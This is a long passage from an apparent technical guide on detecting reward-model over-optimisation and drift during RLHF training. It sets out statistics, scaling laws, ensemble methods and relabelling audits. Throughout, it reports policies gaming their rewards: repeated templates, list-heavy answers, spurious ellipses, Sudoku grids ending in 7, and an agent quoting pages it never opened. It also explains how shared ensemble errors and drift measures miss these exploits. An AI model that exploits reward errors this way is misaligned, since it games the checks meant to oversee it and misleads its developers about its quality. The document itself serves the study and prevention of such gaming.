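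Gao and colleagues used a simpler adjustment, shifting all of a reward model's scores by one constant so that the initial policy averaged zero. This works for comparing averages over a fixed set of prompts, but not for comparing distributions. Suppose C(x) varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and training raises every response's score by 2 points. With normal distributions, only 4.5% of the policy's raw scores exceed the 99th percentile of the raw training scores. Removing C(x) exactly from both sets of scores raises that figure to 37%.

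### Statistics for score drift

The auditor can compare the two sets of centred scores in several ways. The measures below are standard statistics applied here to reward scores, where F_μ and F_π are the cumulative distributions of the training and policy scores:

- quantile shift: the difference between the two sets at a chosen percentile, such as the median
- tail share: the share of policy scores above the 99th percentile of the training scores, which is 1% without drift
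- Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance: max |F_μ(c) − F_π(c)|, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions
- Wasserstein distance: ∫ |F_μ(c) − F_π(c)| dc, the total area between them
- within-prompt spread: the standard deviation of the scores of different responses to one prompt

Measuring the spread of scores within a prompt doesn't require a reference response, because C(x) is the same for every response to that prompt. When the training data have only two responses per prompt, the variance can be estimated by taking half the squared difference between their scores and averaging over prompts.

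In a hypothetical example, the training scores for every prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one run, every score rises by one point. In another, the scores of 80% of responses still follow the original distribution, while the other 20% of responses use a new template that always scores 5.

| Measure | Every response gains a point | A fifth use the template |
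|---|---|---|
| Rise in the mean | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift in the median | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Shift in the 99th percentile | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Tail share | 9% | 21% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Within-prompt spread | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The mean and the Wasserstein distance are the same for both runs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is smaller for the run with the template, although even 100,000 training responses would almost never include a score of 5. This distance can't exceed the share of responses that changed, no matter how far their scores moved. The template is easier to detect in the tail share and the upper quantiles. If the policy later uses the template for every response, the within-prompt spread falls to zero, so the auditor should look for both increases and decreases in the spread.

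The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has the advantage of staying the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. With 1,000 independent scores in each set, it exceeds about 0.06 by chance 5% of the time. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the label-shuffling test used for kernel distances gives a safer threshold.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) plotted the scores of a 52-billion-parameter policy alongside those of the reward model's comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores were well within the range of the data, but its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail. Many of their policies at that stage gave exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

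Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Their labellers had chosen the more harmful response in each harmlessness comparison, so the data contained little guidance on what an excellent response looked like. In this one case, the score drift was largest on the part of the task where the policy behaved badly.

### Why a rising score proves little

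Reward scores should move into the upper tail during reinforcement learning even when training goes well. A rise may come from better answers, from an error the policy has learned to exploit, or from a side effect such as greater length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the reward training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues on length in reinforcement learning from human feedback as reporting the same tendency.

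A length-controlled score estimates how much of the gain would remain if the lengths had not changed. The auditor sorts responses into length bands, averages the policy's scores within each band, and weights those averages by the initial policy's shares. In this invented example, the initial policy's average score is zero:

| Length | Initial share | Initial mean score | Current share | Current mean score |
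|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 50% | −0.5 | 10% | −0.4 |
| 200 to 500 tokens | 40% | 0.4 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Over 500 tokens | 10% | 0.9 | 50% | 1.0 |

The average score has risen to 0.66. With the initial mix of lengths, it would be 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10, so most of the gain comes from writing longer answers. Some of the 0.56 difference may still be real improvement, since some prompts may need longer answers. The calculation requires enough responses from the current policy in every length band.

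Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse. A policy can presumably exploit other features once length no longer raises its reward.

Several checks together can narrow down the explanation. The entries below are tendencies, not rules:

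| Check | Better answers | Exploited error | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gain at unchanged length | Remains | Remains, unless the error concerns length | Mostly disappears |
| Gain on a separately trained reward model | Remains | Shrinks, unless both models share the error | Remains if both models favour length |
| Score after removing a suspect phrase or layout | Changes little | Falls sharply | Changes little, unless the edit shortens the response a lot |

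Even a policy that scores well with a separate evaluator may have converged on a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using smaller language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold evaluator. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold evaluator, which was trained on votes for Reddit stories, still rated that policy highly. The only direct way to find out whether readers would agree with that rating is to collect new human labels.

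### The over-optimisation law

The best-known attempt to predict when rising scores stop reflecting quality is the over-optimisation law of Gao and colleagues. They fitted formulas to the gold scores in their synthetic experiment, using a policy of 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and two ways of optimising against the proxy. With d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), the gain in gold reward R was

- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)
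- for best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β the loss that builds up with distance. The first formula peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd*. For invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL divergence of 55 nats, with a gain of 1.5. The gain falls back to zero by d = 20, or about 400 nats.

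Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they proposed from data with n up to 1,000, also held when they later tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Training reward models on more comparisons also improved gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

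An auditor can't use the law to infer the gold reward from the reward score, because fitting α and β requires gold scores and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. But they found the proxy score a better common scale than KL divergence for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same effect, whereas plots of gold score against proxy score looked similar for both methods.

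Later work has extended the law and revised parts of it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure, and the formula had half the prediction error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed the amount of training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, the largest possible gain is approximately

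σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can gain from moving further only while K is below about log(pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to identify better responses.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The peak gold gain closely followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that line explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact formula. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted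 samples from a fixed model, and left tests with trained policies and human judges to future work.

Raychev and colleagues did train policies, and measured their quality with Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, much as the law would suggest. In other runs, however, weakening the pull towards the starting model fiftyfold raised the best gold rating from below 400 to over 1,100. A run may therefore end before the decline begins. The judges' accuracy on fixed test data was also a poor guide to policy quality. One judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

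### Scoring the policy with a second reward model

A developer without a gold reward can train a second reward model and check whether its scores also rise. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, using one half for "train" reward models and the other for "test" reward models. They trained policies against the "train" models and scored the same responses with the "test" models, at seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

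The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the test score fell behind. In one run that Lambert describes, improvements stopped carrying over after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust. The gap is simple to calculate:

gap = rise in the train model's score − rise in the test model's score

Both rises are relative to the initial policy's scores on the same prompts, which cancels C(x). The auditor should also put both models' scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on held-out training responses.

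A positive gap shows that the policy has gained from something specific to the train model. It doesn't show that the policy has left the support, because the halves also contain different labelling noise, which can produce different errors on familiar responses. Another drawback is that each reward model learns from only half the data.

A small gap is harder to interpret because, as Bai and colleagues warned, both models might fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues later found evidence for this. They pretrained five versions of a T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run gave its choice higher scores than models from other runs did. Bai and colleagues had built both of their reward models on base models pretrained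 on the same data, so their test may have understated the problem.

Training both reward models on the same preference labels causes a similar bias. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2 than with the larger reward model. An auditor therefore learns more from a second model with a different pretraining run and separate labels, though even such models may share errors.

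### Disagreement among several reward models

With more than two reward models, an auditor can measure how much their scores for each response vary. For J models with centred and rescaled scores c₁ … c_J and mean c̄, the disagreement is

D(x, y) = (1/J) · Σⱼ (cⱼ(x, y) − c̄(x, y))²

Centring the scores for each prompt removes constant offsets between reward models. If two models rank a prompt's responses identically but one scores every response exactly 4 points higher, the raw scores give a disagreement of 4 and the centred scores give zero. Different offsets also distort rules that combine scores by taking their median or minimum. For example, the minimum may come from the model with the lowest offset on that prompt, regardless of the response. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in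 each pair towards a sum of zero.

In experiments with 25 reward models for each task, the models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. As the policy changed during reinforcement learning on the summarisation task, the correlation between the models' rankings fell, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

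Developers can also train against the combined score of an ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier methods that use the mean, the lowest score, or a mean adjusted for uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues argued in 2023, using synthetic labels, that ensembles are effective against reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human labels. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs were least prone to over-optimisation, but did not eliminate it.

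Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit by dividing each model's error into a shared part s and an individual part uⱼ. If these parts are independent and the individual parts have equal variance, then

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

variance of the mean score's error = Var(s) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement among the reward models doesn't include their shared error. If five reward models have Var(s) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, their expected disagreement is 0.2 and the error of their mean has a variance of 1.05. With no shared error and Var(u) = 2, the expected disagreement rises to 1.6, but the mean is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.4.

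An auditor needs evidence beyond the reward models' scores to detect an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if the response were one point better and the models shared no error.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If the errors of its J members have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

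J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In their audit, four models gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all four models.

A further test on school mathematics problems used reward models to choose among 32 answers. An ensemble of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average, and overstated the quality of its choices less. No method of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean for choosing correct answers. The language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test had little power to detect differences.

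Shared errors are most damaging when the policy has moved far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. One of their chat policies, trained against an ensemble, used lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. The members all favoured the lists, so disagreement among them would have given little warning of the change, but counting the answers with lists revealed it.

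## Testing whether drift predicts reward-model error

Drift measures are useful only if the reward model makes more errors where drift is high. Measuring drift doesn't show this, because it only compares the policy's outputs with the reward model's training data. An auditor has to collect new quality judgements on a sample of the policy's responses and check whether the reward model agrees with them less often when drift is high.

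### Support and error compared

A response can be inside or outside the support, and the reward model can score it correctly or incorrectly. The table shows what each combination means for training. The counts describe an invented set of 1,000 comparisons, each between a policy response and the initial model's response to the same prompt. In 800 of them, the policy response is inside the support. The reward model's assumed accuracies are 76% inside the support and 58% outside, close to the 75.91% and 58.10% that Dai and colleagues measured.

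| | Score right | Score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the support | 608. Training makes better responses more likely | 192. Training can reinforce bad responses, and the audit gives no warning |
| Outside the support | 116. The policy has found something new that the reward model judges correctly, and the audit gives a false alarm | 84. Training can reinforce bad responses, and the audit gives a warning |

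The audit flags 200 comparisons, but the reward model judges 116 of them correctly. The audit also misses 192 of the reward model's 276 errors. It would catch a larger share of the errors if the policy moved further from the training data. If 800 of the 1,000 responses were outside the support, and the reward model's accuracy inside and outside it stayed the same, the audit would catch 336 of 384 errors.

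Overrating a bad response does more damage than underrating a good one. When the reward model underrates a good response, the policy loses a chance to improve, but when it overrates a bad one, training makes that response more common, so the same error affects more of the policy's outputs.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly from programmatic checkers and language-model judges. They conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment they cite, a policy trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct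 checker. An auditor should therefore record the error rate, the direction of each error, and anything the wrongly scored responses have in common.

### Errors inside the support

Pang and colleagues ran two other Sudoku experiments in which the reward model learned its mistakes from the training data. In one, the data had 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, but 500 of the grids labelled valid were invalid. Those 500 all ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data, yet it accepted all 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 7.

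Reinforcement learning quickly trained the policy to exploit this error. The average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

A check for unseen patterns would pass this policy, because 500 training grids have the same ending. A density ratio would flag it, since the ending's share rose from 0.05% to about 85%, a factor of 1,700. But the ratio would also flag a policy that had moved just as far towards a rare ending with correct labels, and only new labels can distinguish the two cases.

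In the other experiment, the labels were correct but the examples were unrepresentative. The data had 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, and 99.9% of the invalid ones had a repeated number among the last nine. The classifier could therefore score almost perfectly by checking only those nine numbers, and its held-out accuracy was 99.9%. In the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote about 133,000 grids without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, but the invalid ones received an average reward of 0.983.

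Half of the training grids also had no repeat in the last nine numbers, so counting grids with that feature would not reveal anything unfamiliar. A finer representation could reveal the problem, because only about 200 training grids were invalid but had no such repeat. But the auditor would have to know which grids are valid to build that representation, and could use that knowledge to check the reward model's scores directly.

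Pang and colleagues found a similar problem in Chinese-to-English translation. Their reward model predicted whether experts would label each word or punctuation mark an error. In its training data, experts had labelled 98.3% of ellipses error-free. After reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only by imitation. In another run, the policy inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense. That word made up only 0.01% of the training tokens, and experts had labelled about 95% of its occurrences error-free. Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing such words would lead the policy to other features that are harder to recognise.

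### Correct scores outside the support

Few experiments test for responses that are outside the support but correctly scored. The paraphrase and translation tests described earlier found many such responses, but in text that no policy had optimised. In Pang and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar endings, a classifier trained only on grids ending in 1 still rejected 341 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. Some of its learning carried over, but far too little to make it a useful reward.

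*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) found even less transfer in a small test with number puzzles. A reward model picked one of five answers from a fine-tuned language model. On new puzzles of the familiar kind, its picks were correct 60% of the time, almost as often as picks made with the true reward, compared with 43.4% for the language model without selection. On unfamiliar puzzles, its picks were correct 10.5% of the time, or 12.7% when it picked from 20 answers. These figures are low partly because the language model rarely solved such puzzles, but the reward model also fell much further behind the true reward. In PPO training, the policy trained on the reward model began to get worse after a short time, while the one trained on the true reward kept becoming more accurate on both kinds of puzzle.

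These results don't show how often a reward model will be right outside the support in another setting. An auditor has to measure that for the particular reward model, policy and drift measure.

### Relabelling low-drift and high-drift samples

To test this directly, an auditor divides the policy's responses into strata by drift and draws a random sample from each. Low drift could, for example, mean below the median for held-out training responses, and high drift above their 99th percentile. The auditor can pair each sampled response with the initial model's response to the same prompt, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment. People then choose the better response in each pair without seeing the scores or the drift, and the auditor counts how often the reward model made the same choice.

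The number of pairs needed in each stratum depends on the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column of the table assumes that 20% of the new labels are wrong, independently of the reward model's errors. Measured accuracy then falls from 76% to 65.6% and from 58% to 54.8%, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 11.

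| Accuracy at low drift | Accuracy at high drift | Pairs per stratum, perfect labels | Pairs per stratum, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 58% | about 100 | about 320 |
| 76% | 66% | about 320 | about 1,000 |
| 76% | 71% | about 1,200 | about 4,000 |

A test with 100 pairs per stratum can therefore detect a large effect, but it could miss a difference of five or ten points.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though prompt difficulty may explain part of it. The formula that Afrin and Shihab use for ensembles makes eight such responses equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. Labeling one response for each of many prompts is safer.

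The auditor should match the strata for reward score as well as for training step and length, the two confounders in Dai and colleagues' comparison. A low-drift response may also be so similar to the initial model's response that even people find it hard to choose between them, which lowers the reward model's accuracy at low drift and can hide a real effect. If several people label each pair, the auditor can control for this difficulty by comparing pairs on which the labelers agreed equally strongly.

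If high-drift responses make up a larger share of the auditor's sample than of the policy's output, the overall accuracy needs to be reweighted to match the policy's output. Suppose 10% of the policy's responses have high drift, and accuracy is again 76% on low-drift responses and 58% on high-drift ones. The overall accuracy is then 74.2%, whereas a plain average over two strata of equal size would give 67%.

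Measuring calibration takes more data than measuring accuracy. With 100 pairs split into ten confidence bands of ten, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would appear to have a calibration error of about 0.1, because the accuracy in each band varies by chance. For samples of this size, an auditor can instead subtract the accuracy from the average confidence in each stratum. If the average confidence were 80% in both strata, it would exceed the accuracy by 4 points at low drift and 22 points at high drift.

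Even when accuracy differs clearly between strata, drift is a poor guide to which individual scores are wrong. If two strata of equal size have accuracies of 76% and 58%, a randomly chosen error has higher drift than a randomly chosen correct score only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference can help decide where to collect more labels, but it does not justify rejecting single scores. Tests on known bad responses cannot replace relabelling either. Miao and colleagues found that visibly hacked responses were outliers, but an auditor needs to know how many outliers have wrong scores.

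### Reward accuracy during training

In mathematics, every response in a training run can be labeled using an answer key, as the 25,600 responses in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* were. FuturixAI's calibrated judge had a calibration error of 0.074 on these responses, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. The ordinary judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy, about twice the calibrated judge's gap.

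In this run, drift in length would have been a false alarm for reward-model error. The policy's answers to MATH-500 problems grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but the gap between reward and accuracy did not widen. Answers from a policy trained with the answer key grew almost as much, to 1,049 tokens, which suggests the extra length came from learning to solve the problems.

In another run, the error rose without any drift in length. FuturixAI trained the policy on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed at the start. The policy's answers to MATH-500 problems stayed about the same length, at 833 tokens. But on the training problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were, and its calibration error rose to 0.11. The likely cause is the change in prompts, because FuturixAI had calibrated the judge on problems of mixed difficulty. Comparing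 the training prompts with the calibration prompts could have given a warning.

Halving the calibration error did not clearly improve the policy. After the main run, the policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 76.8% on MATH-500, compared with 75.5% for the one trained with the ordinary judge. With only one run each, the difference could be due to chance. The training algorithm compares eight responses to the same prompt, so an error that affects all eight equally cancels out. An auditor should therefore also measure how well the reward ranks responses to the same prompt. When only one of the eight was correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%.

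Other rewards lose accuracy quickly. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward rose throughout, but its accuracy dropped from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 in some 260 steps. The run comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which plots the decline. A small language model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and each answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Reward accuracy is the share of responses for which this reward agrees with the answer key:

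reward accuracy = (1 / MN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[r_vote(yᵢⱼ) = r_key(yᵢⱼ)]

where M is the number of problems, N is the number of answers to each, and 1[…] is 1 if the two rewards are equal and 0 otherwise.

This accuracy can fall during training. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, two of them agree, and the other six all differ. The vote wrongly rewards the two that agree and correctly gives 0 to the other six, so the reward accuracy is 75%. If training then leads the policy to give the popular wrong answer all eight times, the accuracy falls to zero.

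A majority vote has no training data, so this decline is not evidence that leaving the reward model's training data causes errors. The policy can also fail without writing anything new, by repeating a wrong answer it already favoured. The paper's theory describes the same process. With a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimising for one round of votes multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not it is correct.

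In another of the paper's experiments, the collapse did coincide with greater drift from the initial policy. When the policy trained on 32 problems, the KL divergence reached 0.057 after 600 steps and performance stayed stable. With 512 problems, the divergence was about twice as high and the policy exploited the reward in all three repeats. An auditor would have trouble choosing a threshold in advance from such small values.

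Reward accuracy can also recover after a drop. In a test with number puzzles, the same researchers had the model check its own answers. Reward accuracy fell around step 200 as the policy tried to exploit the checks, then rose again and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. An auditor who measured accuracy only at step 200 would have expected the run to fail.

Gupta and Joshi also report a decline with a language-model judge that scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. These measurements track a reward over training, during which time, length and drift all change together. To isolate the effect of drift, an auditor would still need to compare low-drift and high-drift responses from the same training step.

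### Answer keys and other sources of labels

Mathematics problems and some other tasks have answer keys, but most chatbot requests do not. A link between drift and reward-model error on mathematics may not hold for advice or fiction, so testing it there requires labels from people or a trusted model.

Labels can become less accurate as the policy drifts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these errors were differences in language, formatting and notation, which drift measures also detect. A faulty checker could therefore mark high-drift responses as wrong and create a false link between drift and reward-model error. A model used as the gold judge can also mislabel responses. In another study they cite, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that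 the gold judge overrated too. In either case, the auditor should have people check a sample of the labels from each stratum.

Sometimes a developer has answer keys for only a few prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics using a language model's answer to the question "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed with much longer training while the reward kept rising. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but it was largely prevented when the evaluator was shown the true answer for 1% of the prompts.

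Answer keys for 1% of the prompts may be too few to test drift. In a run the size of FuturixAI's, they would give 256 labelled responses to 32 prompts. If the reward's errors were as correlated within a prompt as in the measurement above, those responses would be worth about 54 independent ones. Detecting the difference between 76% and 58% takes about 200 independent responses, or answer keys for nearly 4% of the prompts. If people label each response separately, labelling one response to each of 200 prompts requires fewer labels.

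## Running an audit during training and acting on the result

An auditor can measure drift at regular points in a training run and label outputs from the checkpoints where drift has risen. The procedure below is built from standard statistical methods.

### Freezing the reference and matching the samples

The auditor first freezes the reference by saving the current reward model's weights and the exact prompts, responses and labels used to train it. The tools that turn text into measurements (the action labeller, the cloned model and the encoder) also have to stay fixed, because a new version of a tool could cause a jump in measured drift. If the developers retrain the reward model on additional pairs, the auditor adds those pairs to the reference and recalculates the earlier readings.

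Every checkpoint answers the same prompts, some from the reward model's training data and some from reinforcement learning, with the same temperature, token limit and system prompt. Differences in these settings can look like drift. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their reward model's training pairs at a temperature of 1.0, the reinforcement learning responses at 0.7 and the evaluation responses at 0.01. Comparing the evaluation responses with the training pairs would show a shift even for an untrained policy, because a temperature near zero removes almost all variety from its answers. An audit should use the reinforcement learning settings, because the reward model scores responses generated with those settings.

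The first audit, run on the initial policy before any reinforcement learning, measures how much mismatch existed at the start. Later audits follow a schedule fixed in advance. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared its reward models with a gold model every 300 steps in runs of 6,000 steps.

### Noise floors and thresholds

The noise floor is the drift that a measure shows when nothing has changed. To estimate it, the auditor splits the reward training data in half by prompt, keeping both responses to a prompt together. The auditor uses half A as the reference and fits the cloned model and the covariance matrix on it alone. Samples from half B stand in for a policy that has not drifted, and they should match the audit samples in size and in the number of responses per prompt. The auditor also compares the policy with half A, so that neither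 set of responses being compared with the reference was used to fit the model or the matrix.

The next step is to draw prompts from half B with replacement, keep all the responses to each, recalculate every measure, and repeat this several thousand times. Drawing individual responses instead would understate the noise, because responses to the same prompt are correlated. With four responses to each of 250 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. Resampling the policy's prompts in the same way gives an interval for each of its measurements.

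Half A should stay fixed throughout. A resampled copy would contain only about 63% of its prompts, so some transitions would be missing from the reference and the resampling itself would raise the unseen-transition rate.

An audit with five measures and 20 checkpoints makes 100 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would expect five in a run where nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 100, which is stricter than necessary when the measures tend to rise together. A less wasteful method records the largest deviation in each resample from half B:

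M = maxₖ |dₖ − d̄ₖ| / sₖ

where dₖ is the value of measure k in that resample, and d̄ₖ and sₖ are its mean and standard deviation over all resamples. The limit for 20 checkpoints is the 99.75th percentile of M, because 5% divided by 20 is 0.25%. If that percentile is 3.2, each measure's limit lies 3.2 standard deviations from its mean.

A reading beyond its limit shows that the policy's outputs differ from the reward model's training data. A successful run will also cross some of these limits, so crossing one is a reason to collect labels and use them to decide whether to stop.

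### An invented run with three checkpoints

Suppose an agent searches the web and writes short reports with quotations. Its reward model scores whole traces and was trained on 25,000 pairs of traces. At each checkpoint, the auditor collects two traces for each of 500 prompts and asks people to judge 200 pairs. At step 0, both traces in a pair come from the initial policy. At later checkpoints, one comes from the current policy and the other from the initial policy. All the numbers in this example are invented.

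| Measure | Noise limit | Step 0 | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth ratio at 2,000 tokens | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Unseen transitions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Mean surprisal, nats per token | 0.93–1.07 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Hidden states farther out than 99% of held-out ones | 2.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 9.0% |
| Centred scores above 99% of training scores | 2.2% | 1.4% | 10% | 31% |
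| Reward-model accuracy on fresh labels | – | 75% | 74% | 61% |

The hidden states are already beyond their limit at step 0 because an older model wrote the training pairs. The reward model's 75% accuracy suggests that this mismatch does little harm.

At step 300, traces have become much longer and scores have risen, while transitions and surprisal are within their limits and the hidden states have hardly moved. Each measure responds to a different kind of change, so taking a majority vote among them would be a mistake. The auditor checks whether the extra length could have led the reward model to score traces wrongly. About 6,000 of the reward model's training traces are longer than 2,000 tokens, so long traces are well represented, and most of the rise in score remains after controlling for length. Half of the 200 fresh pairs involve a long trace. The reward model is right on 73% of those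 and 75% of the rest.

This is encouraging, but the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so accuracy on long traces could be as much as 14 points lower. The auditor lets training continue, saves the checkpoint and orders more labels on long traces. Detecting a ten-point fall takes about 320 pairs in each group.

By step 600 every measure is beyond its limit, although the depth ratio has barely changed since step 300. The new transitions come from traces in which the agent quotes a page straight after a search, without opening it. These traces appear in 60 of the 200 labelled pairs. The reward model is right on only 20 of those 60 (33%), compared with 102 of the other 140. This is worse than guessing, so on these pairs the reward model tends to score the traces that people reject higher. The developers stop the run and return to the step-300 checkpoint. They then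 have to repair the reward model, or the policy will probably learn the same habit again.

### Collecting labels on current responses

The most direct repair is to have people judge samples from the current policy and retrain the reward model on those judgments. This adds information about how people rate the new responses, which the cheaper repairs can't do without some other check on quality. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 after finding that their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had little data.

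Wolf and colleagues tested the practice over four rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. In later rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

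Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, though this may be because the pooled data were larger. With the amount of data held constant, a mixture of old and new labels did slightly better than the newest labels alone. Old pairs remain useful, probably because the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model in this comparison and so again produced responses similar to those in the old pairs. Restarting was also the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. In the invented run, this favours returning to step 300, or even step 0, over continuing from step 600 with a better reward model.

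*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's social chat characters. For each version, the team gathered new conversations and preference labels, retrained the reward models and then updated the policy. They also tracked how often a reward model ranked the new version's response above the old one's, which is called the win rate.

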